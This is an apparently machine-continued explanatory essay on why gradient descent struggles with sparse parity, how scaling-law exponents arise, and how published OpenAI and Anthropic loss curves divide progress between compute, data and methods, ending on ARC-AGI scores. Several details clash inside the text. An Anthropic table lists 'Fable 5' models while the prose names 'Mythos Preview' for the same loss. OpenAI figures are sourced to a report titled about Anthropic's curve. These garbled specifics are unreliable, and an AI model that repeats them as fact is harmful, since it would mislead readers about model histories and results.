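Gradient descent succeeds on small puzzles. Barak and colleagues tried strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions, so the hardest puzzle had 27,405 possible sets of positions. They used 15 network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of these settings, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the statistical-query bound, so the networks came fairly close to the best a learner of this kind can do.

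Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. The researchers found good evidence that training was not a random search, despite the sudden rise. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw.

Gradient descent can pick out the relevant positions because their slopes differ slightly from those of irrelevant ones. If position i is relevant, multiplying xᵢ by the label cancels one factor and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the multiplication adds a factor, giving a product of k + 1 bits. A simple unit responds to the overall balance of ones and zeros, which correlates slightly more with a product of few bits than with a product of many. With n = 100 and k = 3, the slopes are roughly 1/100 for relevant positions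 and 1/10,000 for irrelevant ones, ignoring constants. Each training step therefore strengthens the relevant weights a little, long before accuracy improves. The network that learned modular addition also made steady progress before its test score rose.

This advantage shrinks quickly as k grows, and on longer strings in the experiments, the number of steps began to rise faster than the original trend. Training cannot realistically find ten relevant positions among 100 random bits from the labels alone.

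In October 2026, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, worked out how a larger network can help. For a fixed k and a particular class of networks, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the rule becomes detectable when

effective width × number of fresh examples ≈ nᵏ⁻¹

Effective width counts only units that respond differently, so 1,000 copies of one unit count once. With n = 100 and k = 3, the product of effective width and the number of examples is 10,000. A network with ten different units would need about 1,000 examples, and one with 100 different units would need about 100. Units that each look at a small pool of positions get a stronger signal, but it takes many of them to cover all the combinations.

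The finished rule needs only a few of those units, so large networks may be useful partly because they make rules easier to find, even if much smaller networks could represent the same rules. But at k = 10, a network with a million different units would still need around 10¹² examples.

### Noise

However, elimination relies on every label being correct. It adds equations together, and a sum is wrong whenever an odd number of its labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is right only 50.3% of the time.

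A learner can instead pick 100 examples at random, run elimination on them, and try again if the answer doesn't fit the rest of the data. With 5% of labels wrong, about one set in 170 is free of errors, so the method is still practical. With 25% wrong, only about one set in 3 trillion is free of errors.

Better methods exist when few positions are relevant. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise (extended Abstract)* reports that earlier ones needed at least as many steps as there are ways to choose half that number of positions. For ten relevant positions out of 100, that means choosing five, which can be done in about 75 million ways. The paper presents a method whose running time grows more slowly when, in this example, between about 10% and 32% of labels are wrong. The running time still grows exponentially with k, the number of relevant positions.

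Averages are less affected by wrong labels, because the errors partly cancel. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) designed two-layer networks that beat classical algorithms on short strings with extreme noise. In one case, with 26 bits and 49.8% of labels wrong, repeated elimination took more than three days on 64 processor cores. Since most real data contains errors, discarding the exact constraints in individual examples isn't always a mistake.

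The statistical-query bound is a theorem, so no new algorithm can overturn it, and Singh and colleagues only refine it. Researchers only assume that noisy parity is hard for every algorithm, and a clever method could refute this. Cryptographers still depend on the assumption. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, revised in September, describe it as a foundation for systems that include public-key encryption.

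### A network that can imitate any learner

An older theorem seems to contradict all of this. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided that it starts from the right network. The idea is to turn the network into a computer:

1. Choose an efficient learning algorithm, such as elimination.
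2. Build a network whose starting weights encode that algorithm.
3. Train it on one example at a time, so that the updates carry out the algorithm's steps.

The network reaches essentially the same accuracy as the algorithm it imitates, even with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients. This doesn't violate the statistical-query bound, because a gradient from one example contains information that an average over many examples loses. Abbe and Sandon also proved a limit that depends on the number of examples per step, m:

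error ≥ ½ − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and J is the total size of the gradients that the network would receive from random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen rules. For rules on ten positions out of 100, C is one in 1.7 × 10¹³. With one example per step, the term in brackets is greater than 1, and the formula may not rule anything out. With very large batches, the bracketed term raised to its power shrinks to about 0.0005, so the error stays close to one half unless J is much larger than σ.

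Abbe and Sandon's theorem shows that gradient descent can in principle learn rules like parity, but it doesn't help an ordinary training run. Someone must already know the learning algorithm and write it into the starting weights, and gradient descent then only executes it. Developers don't start from weights constructed this way, and Abbe and Sandon grant that there may be no practical reason to. They conjecture that networks with random starting weights fail on problems like parity, even without added noise.

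A large language model could also get around the problem by recognizing a parity puzzle and writing a program that performs elimination. However, it would have learned about elimination from people's writing, not discovered it from the labels.

### Intermediate steps and easier examples

Parity becomes easy to learn when each example also shows the running result after every relevant position. The first result depends on one bit, so the learner has 100 candidates to check. The second combines that known bit with one of the remaining 99. Finding all ten bits this way requires 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 checks instead of 1.7 × 10¹³.

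Sometimes the label itself contains the intermediate steps, as in a "staircase" function, which adds the first relevant bit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite a proof that a variant of gradient descent can learn such functions efficiently, because each term makes the next one easier to find.

Easier examples can also help. Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of being a one, instead of 50%. When a relevant position holds a one, the label is odd if the other nine relevant positions contain an even number of ones, which happens about 57% of the time. When an irrelevant position holds a one, the label is odd only about 45% of the time. If ones and zeros are equally likely, both figures are exactly 50%. Around ten thousand of the easier examples would be enough to separate most relevant positions from irrelevant ones, and the learner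 could then move on to ordinary strings. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can efficiently learn parities when the inputs aren't uniformly random.

This fits the earlier case of the network that could combine many more image judgments once it got feedback on each one. It may also help explain why large models can learn long procedures from text, which is full of worked solutions and simple cases. Models don't have this help where nobody has written down the steps.

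Real data is probably much easier for gradient descent to learn than random parity. Lavie and colleagues explain that in simple models gradient descent fits the lower-degree parts of a function first, and uses higher-degree parts only for what remains. Most natural patterns have lower-degree parts to start from, which a parity over ten random bits lacks. They also note that networks often generalize even when the conditions of the available proofs don't hold. Encrypted data does contain structure that gradient descent will miss. We don't know how much of the undiscovered structure in science is similarly hard to find, and we can't work it out from the parity theorems.

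### Whether the data or the learner sets the exponents

A scaling law averages over a huge number of patterns, some easy and some hard. If the data alone fixes its exponents, no new algorithm could make loss fall more steeply. A common theory suggests that the data does fix them. Word frequencies in text follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. If patterns have a similar distribution and models learn the common ones first, loss should follow a power law too.

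*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether the data needs such a distribution. The researchers built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking randomly from point to point, and trained small transformers to predict the next step. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one. They then repeated the experiment with increasingly realistic text. In the table, a higher exponent means that loss falls faster as the model or the dataset grows.

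| Training data | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each word depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text (slightly different training settings) | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The training data clearly affects the model-size exponent, which falls as the text becomes more complex. The dataset-size exponent stays close to 0.5 for everything that resembles language, which fits Liu and Gore's view that general features of today's networks keep it near that value. The experiments mostly used two-layer transformers, so the exact values may not carry over to large models. The random walks show only that scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data, and the exponents for natural text could still come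 from such power laws.

The second row directly compares learners. For text in which each word depends only on the previous one, a program can count how often each word follows each other word. The paper shows that its excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so its exponent is 1. To halve its excess loss, the counting program needs twice as much data, while the transformer needs about 3.5 times as much. Since the data is the same, the difference must come from the learner.

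The counting program is better because it was designed on the assumption that only the previous word matters. On real text, it would ignore all the words before that one and soon stop improving. The comparison proves that a learner can change the exponent, but it doesn't provide a general learner that does so for language.

### Compressing the data

Wang and colleagues, who estimated how much data a slightly higher exponent could save, also proved that the exponent can increase much more under certain conditions. Their universal compression theorem starts from the fact that the average loss over a dataset doesn't depend on the order of the examples. When many examples are close together, a few weighted ones can replace them.

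For instance, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an average of 2 and an average square of 6. If you keep only 0, 2 and 4, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, both averages stay the same. A smooth function that depends mainly on those averages will hardly change. The full method finds clusters of similar examples and also matches the averages of higher powers, so the error becomes very small.

If a dataset of d examples can be compressed to √d without losing accuracy, the scaling exponent doubles. Researchers achieved this in a toy task where a small network with two inputs learned to imitate another from noisy examples. In a related test, 1,000 weighted examples worked almost as well as the original 10,000, and much better than 1,000 chosen at random.

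Several assumptions stand between this result and language models:

- The theorem requires smooth functions. Wang and colleagues say that it isn't clear in theory whether the outcome of a whole training run stays smooth enough, although their experiments worked with networks that aren't smooth.
- Each example must have few dimensions. For the proven error to vanish, the method needs clusters of at least about 30 million examples in ten dimensions, and the number for 1,000 dimensions has more than 800 digits.
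- The dataset may have to be enormous. In the best case, d examples shrink to about (log d)ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions. With a trillion examples in ten dimensions, natural logarithms and no constants, that comes to more than 10¹⁴, so the formula promises no saving at all.

Wang and colleagues cite studies that put the effective dimension of language at around ten, and they expect practical versions to do better than the proven limits. They also say their current algorithm is too slow and uses too much memory in high dimensions.

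The larger problem for the debate about data efficiency is that the method needs the full dataset before it can compress it. The doubled exponent therefore applies to the number of compressed examples, not to the amount of raw experience. Compression could reduce the compute needed for repeated training, but a child can't collect a trillion words and then choose the most useful ones.

### Structure for a learner with limited computation

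Epiplexity, the measure from Finzi and colleagues, gives a more practical way to study what a learner can get from data. A dataset can be described by a model plus whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the information in the model that makes this total description shortest, considering only models that run within a fixed amount of computation. The rest of the description counts as random.

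A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens and then stays flat, the area is ½ × 2 × 1 billion, or a billion bits. Pure noise gives an area near zero because the loss never falls. A very repetitive file also gives a small area because the loss falls almost at once.

The measure can rise when ordinary measures of information stay the same. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, started from a short set of rules and produced a large model full of strategy. Computation had turned the rules into structure that a limited learner could use. The order of the data also matters. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the text contains the same information either way. Some orderings led networks to learn more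 structure and do better on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss was worse. A search that ranks learning methods only by loss could therefore reject an improvement.

Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity tracks performance on unfamiliar tasks and helps explain why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images. Unlike the compression experiments, these comparisons use the kinds of data developers use. But the loss-curve estimate depends on the network that produced the curve. Parity labels look like noise to a network that can't find the relevant positions, yet elimination can predict them all after about 100 examples. A low estimate may therefore mean that the data contains little structure, or that gradient descent failed to find it.

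## How much progress came from scale, data and better methods

Loss curves are just as hard to interpret when they come from finished commercial models. A new model may predict text better than the last one because its developer made it larger, chose better text or improved the training method, and the curve looks the same in each case. Supporters of scaling and people who expect more from better algorithms can therefore both cite the same drop in loss as evidence.

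### The published losses

Leading AI companies rarely disclose their loss figures. OpenAI did so in November 2026, as part of a proposal for common limits on advanced models. Cotra and Denain explain that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The losses use natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

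The table below gives the main values. The two oldest come from overfeed.news and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
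|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | |

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, who helped develop the 2020 scaling laws, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

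| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

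Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower losses therefore don't mean that its models predict three times as well. The comparison of capability scores is also slightly uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

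Both curves get steeper in 2026, but OpenAI's steepens much more. In METR's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra took about a year and a half, but would have taken more than six years at the older rate. METR has since widened its estimate of the acceleration from about sevenfold to between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

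Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which reached 0.250 in April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then to the November internal model. The rate only doubled, and even that slightly overstates the recent speedup, because an internal model appears on the chart earlier than it would if Anthropic waited to release it.

### Better methods, late scaling or a faulty measurement

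The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump in OpenAI's curve mostly reflects delayed scaling. By gw's account, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its training problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and used its spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, and gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, so there was enough time. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

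A scaling formula gives a rough idea of how much extra compute would be needed. Suppose the reducible loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.16, near the values that researchers have fitted for other models. OpenAI hasn't published a floor for its test code, and the answer depends heavily on it:

- With a floor of 0, going from 0.902 to 0.761 takes about 3 times the compute.
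- With a floor of 0.5, it takes about 15 times.
- With a floor of 0.6, it takes about 51 times.

Pretraining compute across the industry grows about fourfold a year, according to the estimate Kim and colleagues used, so two years of postponed growth would be a 16-fold increase. Late scaling could therefore explain the whole fall if the floor is 0.5 or lower, but not if it is 0.6. However, even gw's version includes two years of better methods, so it doesn't rely on scale alone.

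Anthropic's disclosures give more support to better methods. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. That limit is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022, but less than outsiders had assumed the Claude models needed. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

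Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's progress came from methods without knowing the compute behind each model. OpenAI's chart doesn't show compute either, and Raschka would like to see it redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Scale would explain the fall if the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, while better data or methods would explain it if they lay below that curve.

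Part of the acceleration may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be one, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but he notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this.

Longer tokens can make a model look worse. If a file contains 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, its total surprisal is 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total stays at 910, the loss per token rises to 1.01, although the model predicts the file just as well as before. If uncorrected, such a change would have hidden some of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve look too flat and the break in 2026 too sharp.

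Ord also worries about OpenAI's use of code to test its models, because recent models train more heavily on code. A model could improve a lot on this test without getting much better at anything else. Ivanov checked for this in open models by measuring their perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other data, after correcting for tokenizer differences. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the main result. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it doesn't show how OpenAI changed its own training data.

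Of the three readings, late scaling best explains why OpenAI's curve bends so much more than Anthropic's. Techkoll reports that METR also attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss staying relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. At both companies, the internal model from November 2026 has a loss about 19% below that of a leading model from early 2025. We would expect this match if OpenAI had caught up after a slow start, but it could be a coincidence, since the two sets of test data probably have different floors.

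### What improved while loss stood still

OpenAI's o3 had a loss 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly the same loss.

Kaplan credits these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. He still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, though Faisal quotes him as saying it gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". OpenAI had found a different way to use its computing power, so the long flat stretch doesn't show that AI progress had slowed or that pretraining had reached its limit.

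Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect of this change in four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted later ones. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

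The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch also notes that models began to use more computation when answering during the same months, so it can't separate the effect of that extra computation from the effect of training with its data.

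Progress has continued at roughly the faster pace. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, about 13 points a year. Ivanov cites a more recent Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year.

The puzzle reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a break. In a METR research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in two ways: how well they predict one token, and how effectively they use many tokens to solve a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of many tokens at first, and mainly in prediction later.

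A calculation shows why using many tokens well matters so much. A model that makes a fatal error in 1% of steps completes a 100-step solution about 37% of the time. If it learns to find and fix nine out of ten of those errors, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This might not change its predictions for ordinary code. METR describes the explanation as tentative, and its notes get less review than its reports.

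The order of events also affects how much credit AI should get for recent progress. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled its pace once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. If the frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before, and it isn't. Large-scale reinforcement learning could therefore have caused both accelerations, just later at Anthropic.

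That conflicts with METR's guess that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's speed-up. Both causes may have contributed, and the similar size of the two jumps doesn't prove a common cause. But coding agents were much weaker in 2024 and can't explain OpenAI's jump, so timing alone doesn't show that they explain Anthropic's.

### Seven years of data and model designs

Company loss curves mix so many changes that the best way to separate them is to vary one at a time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this for public pretraining methods from 2019 to 2025, in the study of datasets and network designs that Patel cites against his critics. Their procedure was as follows:

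1. For each year, choose one openly published model recipe, including the network's design, its starting weights and the settings for training.
2. For each year, also choose a public collection of training text.
3. Train models that combine recipes and text from different years, with several amounts of compute up to 10¹⁹ operations.
4. Score them on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.
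5. Work out how much less compute a model needs to reach the same score when it has newer text, a newer recipe or both.

Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss, because the models were trained on different text and each has an advantage on text that resembles its own. They used test scores instead, and repeated runs with different random starting points because those scores are noisier.

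The recipes ranged from GPT-2, in 2019, to OLMo-2. The text ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text that would improve a model.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency at 10¹⁹ operations |
|---|---|
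| Newer text | 12.0 times |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 times |

The gains from newer recipes and newer datasets were mostly independent. Adding a fixed benefit for each recipe to a fixed benefit for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so newer recipes also worked on older text. If the gains in the table multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

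This is the clearest available comparison between data and methods, but it covers only small models. A budget of 10¹⁹ operations can train a 200-million-parameter network on about 8 billion tokens. Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much compute, and a run of 10²⁶ operations uses 10 million times as much.

Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models. A small network can't store much, so useless pages take up space it could use for something better. A large network has room to spare and may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a developer would have to repeat it dozens of times to fill a long training run. Patel and Han note that leading models now train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-recommended number of tokens for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

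Another effect could work in the opposite direction. OpenWebText has only 9 billion tokens, so a run as long as Chinchilla's would have to go through it more than 150 times. A 2019 developer with 2022 hardware would have run out of new text, and a larger collection would have helped much more than it did in this experiment. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

The experiment also leaves out post-training, the private methods of large companies and text written by models. This synthetic text is particularly important for future progress because developers can filter a fixed supply of web pages only so much, and gains from data would eventually stall without a new source. Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic text could be that source, and they have no evidence that it can't.

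### Improvements that grow with compute

The 3.7-fold gain from model recipes is surprisingly low. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 machine-learning conference paper, looked at a longer period and reached a much higher estimate. Another group later summarized it as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which means the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. The uncertainty range for that halving time was wide, from roughly 2 to 22 months. Halving every 22 months would give only a 64-fold gain over those 11 years.

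In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold efficiency gain came from. They removed important innovations of the period from small models to see how much efficiency each had contributed. Those innovations together accounted for less than a factor of 10. The researchers estimated from published work that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10. The total was below 100, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

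Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained models at several scales. Transformers had a better scaling exponent than LSTMs, the older kind of language network, so their advantage grew with compute. The benefit of many other innovations changed little with scale. When the researchers extrapolated the results to larger models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

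A change in method whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute is a scale-dependent improvement. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C⁻ᵖ under the old method and as C⁻^q under the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs an amount proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as

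C^(q/p − 1)

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a mixture of experts, a network in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The formula above produces this increase if q is only about 11% larger than p, for instance if q is 0.178 and p is 0.16. In a small experiment, that difference between the exponents would be hard to distinguish from noise.

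Gundlach and colleagues' estimate depends on a long extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a modern language model. A slightly different slope would change their figure of 6,930 considerably. The general finding is better supported, because it only requires the gap between the two kinds of network to widen across the sizes they tested. It implies that a claim about how many times more efficient algorithms have become is incomplete without an amount of compute.

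Scale-dependence also means there is no single correct way to divide the credit for progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025. In 2026 it uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the result. The overall gain is therefore 10 times. The new methods are worth 3.3 times as much compute at the 2026 budget, but would have been worth only 2.5 times as much at the 2025 budget.

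| How to divide the tenfold gain | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the run first, then change the methods | 3 times | 3.3 times |
| Change the methods first, then enlarge the run | 4 times | 2.5 times |

Both rows describe the same two models, and neither is wrong. They differ because part of the gain comes from compute and methods interacting, so it belongs to both. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains in efficiency come from calculations like the one in the top row, which counts the benefit of the larger run as a gain from methods. The two answers are fairly close here because compute only tripled, but they could be very far apart over a decade in which compute grew many thousands of times.

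### Removing obstacles to scaling

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in an August 2026 essay, *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, that much research on model design has removed problems that stop developers from using more compute. His argument offers an explanation for why a better network design would need a large training run to show its benefit. Patel and Han use it to interpret their own results.

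Better starting weights and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, matter little to a five-layer network but may determine whether a 100-layer network works at all. Training calculates the gradient by passing it backwards through the layers. If every layer shrinks the gradient by 10%, 59% of it remains after five layers but only 0.003% after 100, so the earliest layers of the deeper network hardly learn. If every layer enlarges it by 10%, it grows 1.6-fold over five layers and almost 14,000-fold over 100, which makes training unstable. These methods prevent both problems.

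Long texts run into a different limit because, in ordinary attention, a transformer compares each token with every earlier one. That takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for a million tokens. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. FlashAttention makes all of them, but in small blocks, so the chip doesn't have to write the full table of results to slower memory and read it back.

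FlashAttention made much longer texts practical, but it gives the same answer as ordinary attention and doesn't reduce the number of operations in the main calculation. Comparisons by number of operations, such as Patel and Han's, therefore don't measure this benefit, or the benefit of any change that lets a company run thousands of chips together without a failure. Patel and Han measured how much better a 2025 recipe uses a small compute budget, but didn't measure how much larger a budget it can use.

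Mixtures of experts work in a similar way. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token. It needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary network of 50 billion parameters, but can store far more knowledge. This extra capacity can be very useful when the network trains on trillions of tokens, but is of little use when there isn't much training text.

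Millidge's argument fits Liu and Gore's theory that improvements within today's family of networks leave the scaling exponent almost unchanged. If most new designs mainly let gradient descent learn more of what it already learns well, at a larger size, we shouldn't expect them to find computational structure that a smaller transformer could never have found.

The transformer is harder to classify. An LSTM reads tokens in order and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, which limits how fast it can train and how much it can remember. One can describe the transformer as removing those limits or as a better learner with a steeper scaling curve, and both descriptions seem accurate. The distinction between a new way to learn and a way to keep scaling is therefore less clear than people in the debate often assume. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that changes this large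 are rare.

### Whether scale and algorithms are alternatives

Published estimates disagree about whether compute or better algorithms contributed more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that growth in compute had contributed more over the years it covered. More recently, *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guessed that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress. Methods may have become more important, as Kaplan believes. But part of the disagreement could also come from different definitions, since only some people count better data and reinforcement learning as algorithms. Even perfect data wouldn't settle the percentages without a rule for dividing credit for gains that depend on both compute and methods.

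Most of the evidence suggests that scale and better methods each made the other more valuable. The transformer was worth much more to developers who could train large models, and large training runs would have failed without changes that kept them stable. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress for small models was much slower than people had assumed. Developers without large amounts of compute would have received only a fraction of the gains that algorithms brought to frontier models.

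Companies still have to choose how to spend their compute, because chips used for one enormous training run are unavailable for experiments, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that the total compute in a single run has become a poor guide to capability, but he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, Anthropic's relatively small training runs are not evidence that it could have done without scale, because it needed a lot of computing power to discover how to make those runs so efficient.

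Better data is a partial exception. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain appeared in small models, and many methods that get more from a fixed amount of text may also help at that size. Someone with a modest budget can benefit from these methods immediately. The methods may even be less useful to the largest companies, which can compensate for poor text with a bigger network.

We also can't conclude from the past decade that every good learning method needs scale. Researchers who train large models keep the methods that help large models, so a method that did well on 100 million words but fell behind on a trillion would probably have disappeared from the record. A method that learns from as little text as a person does might be one such method, with its greatest advantage where text is scarce. Almost none of the improvements in these studies came from research that was looking for a learner that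 data-efficient.

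## Do small or specialised learners beat large general models?

Data-efficient learners have a good chance to show an advantage on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples of it, so a system can't prepare by memorizing answers. François Chollet published the first set in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains the tests and runs a yearly contest on limited hardware. Researchers have tested tiny networks, program-search systems and the largest general-purpose models on these puzzles.

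### New rules from a few examples

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, with a starting grid and a finished grid in each pair. The solver then gets a new starting grid and has to produce the finished one. In one puzzle from the original set, the starting grids have green squares on a black background, and in the finished grids the black squares inside closed green loops have turned yellow. Shapes with a gap stay empty. One wrong square makes the answer wrong, but the solver usually has two attempts.

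Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. An ordinary exam can't separate this from how much the system already knows. The puzzles therefore require no language or facts, only ideas people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. A solver that has seen a thousand other puzzles still has to work out the rule about closed loops.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complex puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced them with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player sees only a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more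 actions than they did.

### How the large models caught up

Large models did badly on each version at first. GPT-3 solved none of the original puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. A preview of the reasoning model o3 reached 76% at the end of that year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started low but rose much faster. The best model scored 0.51% when the benchmark launched, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September.

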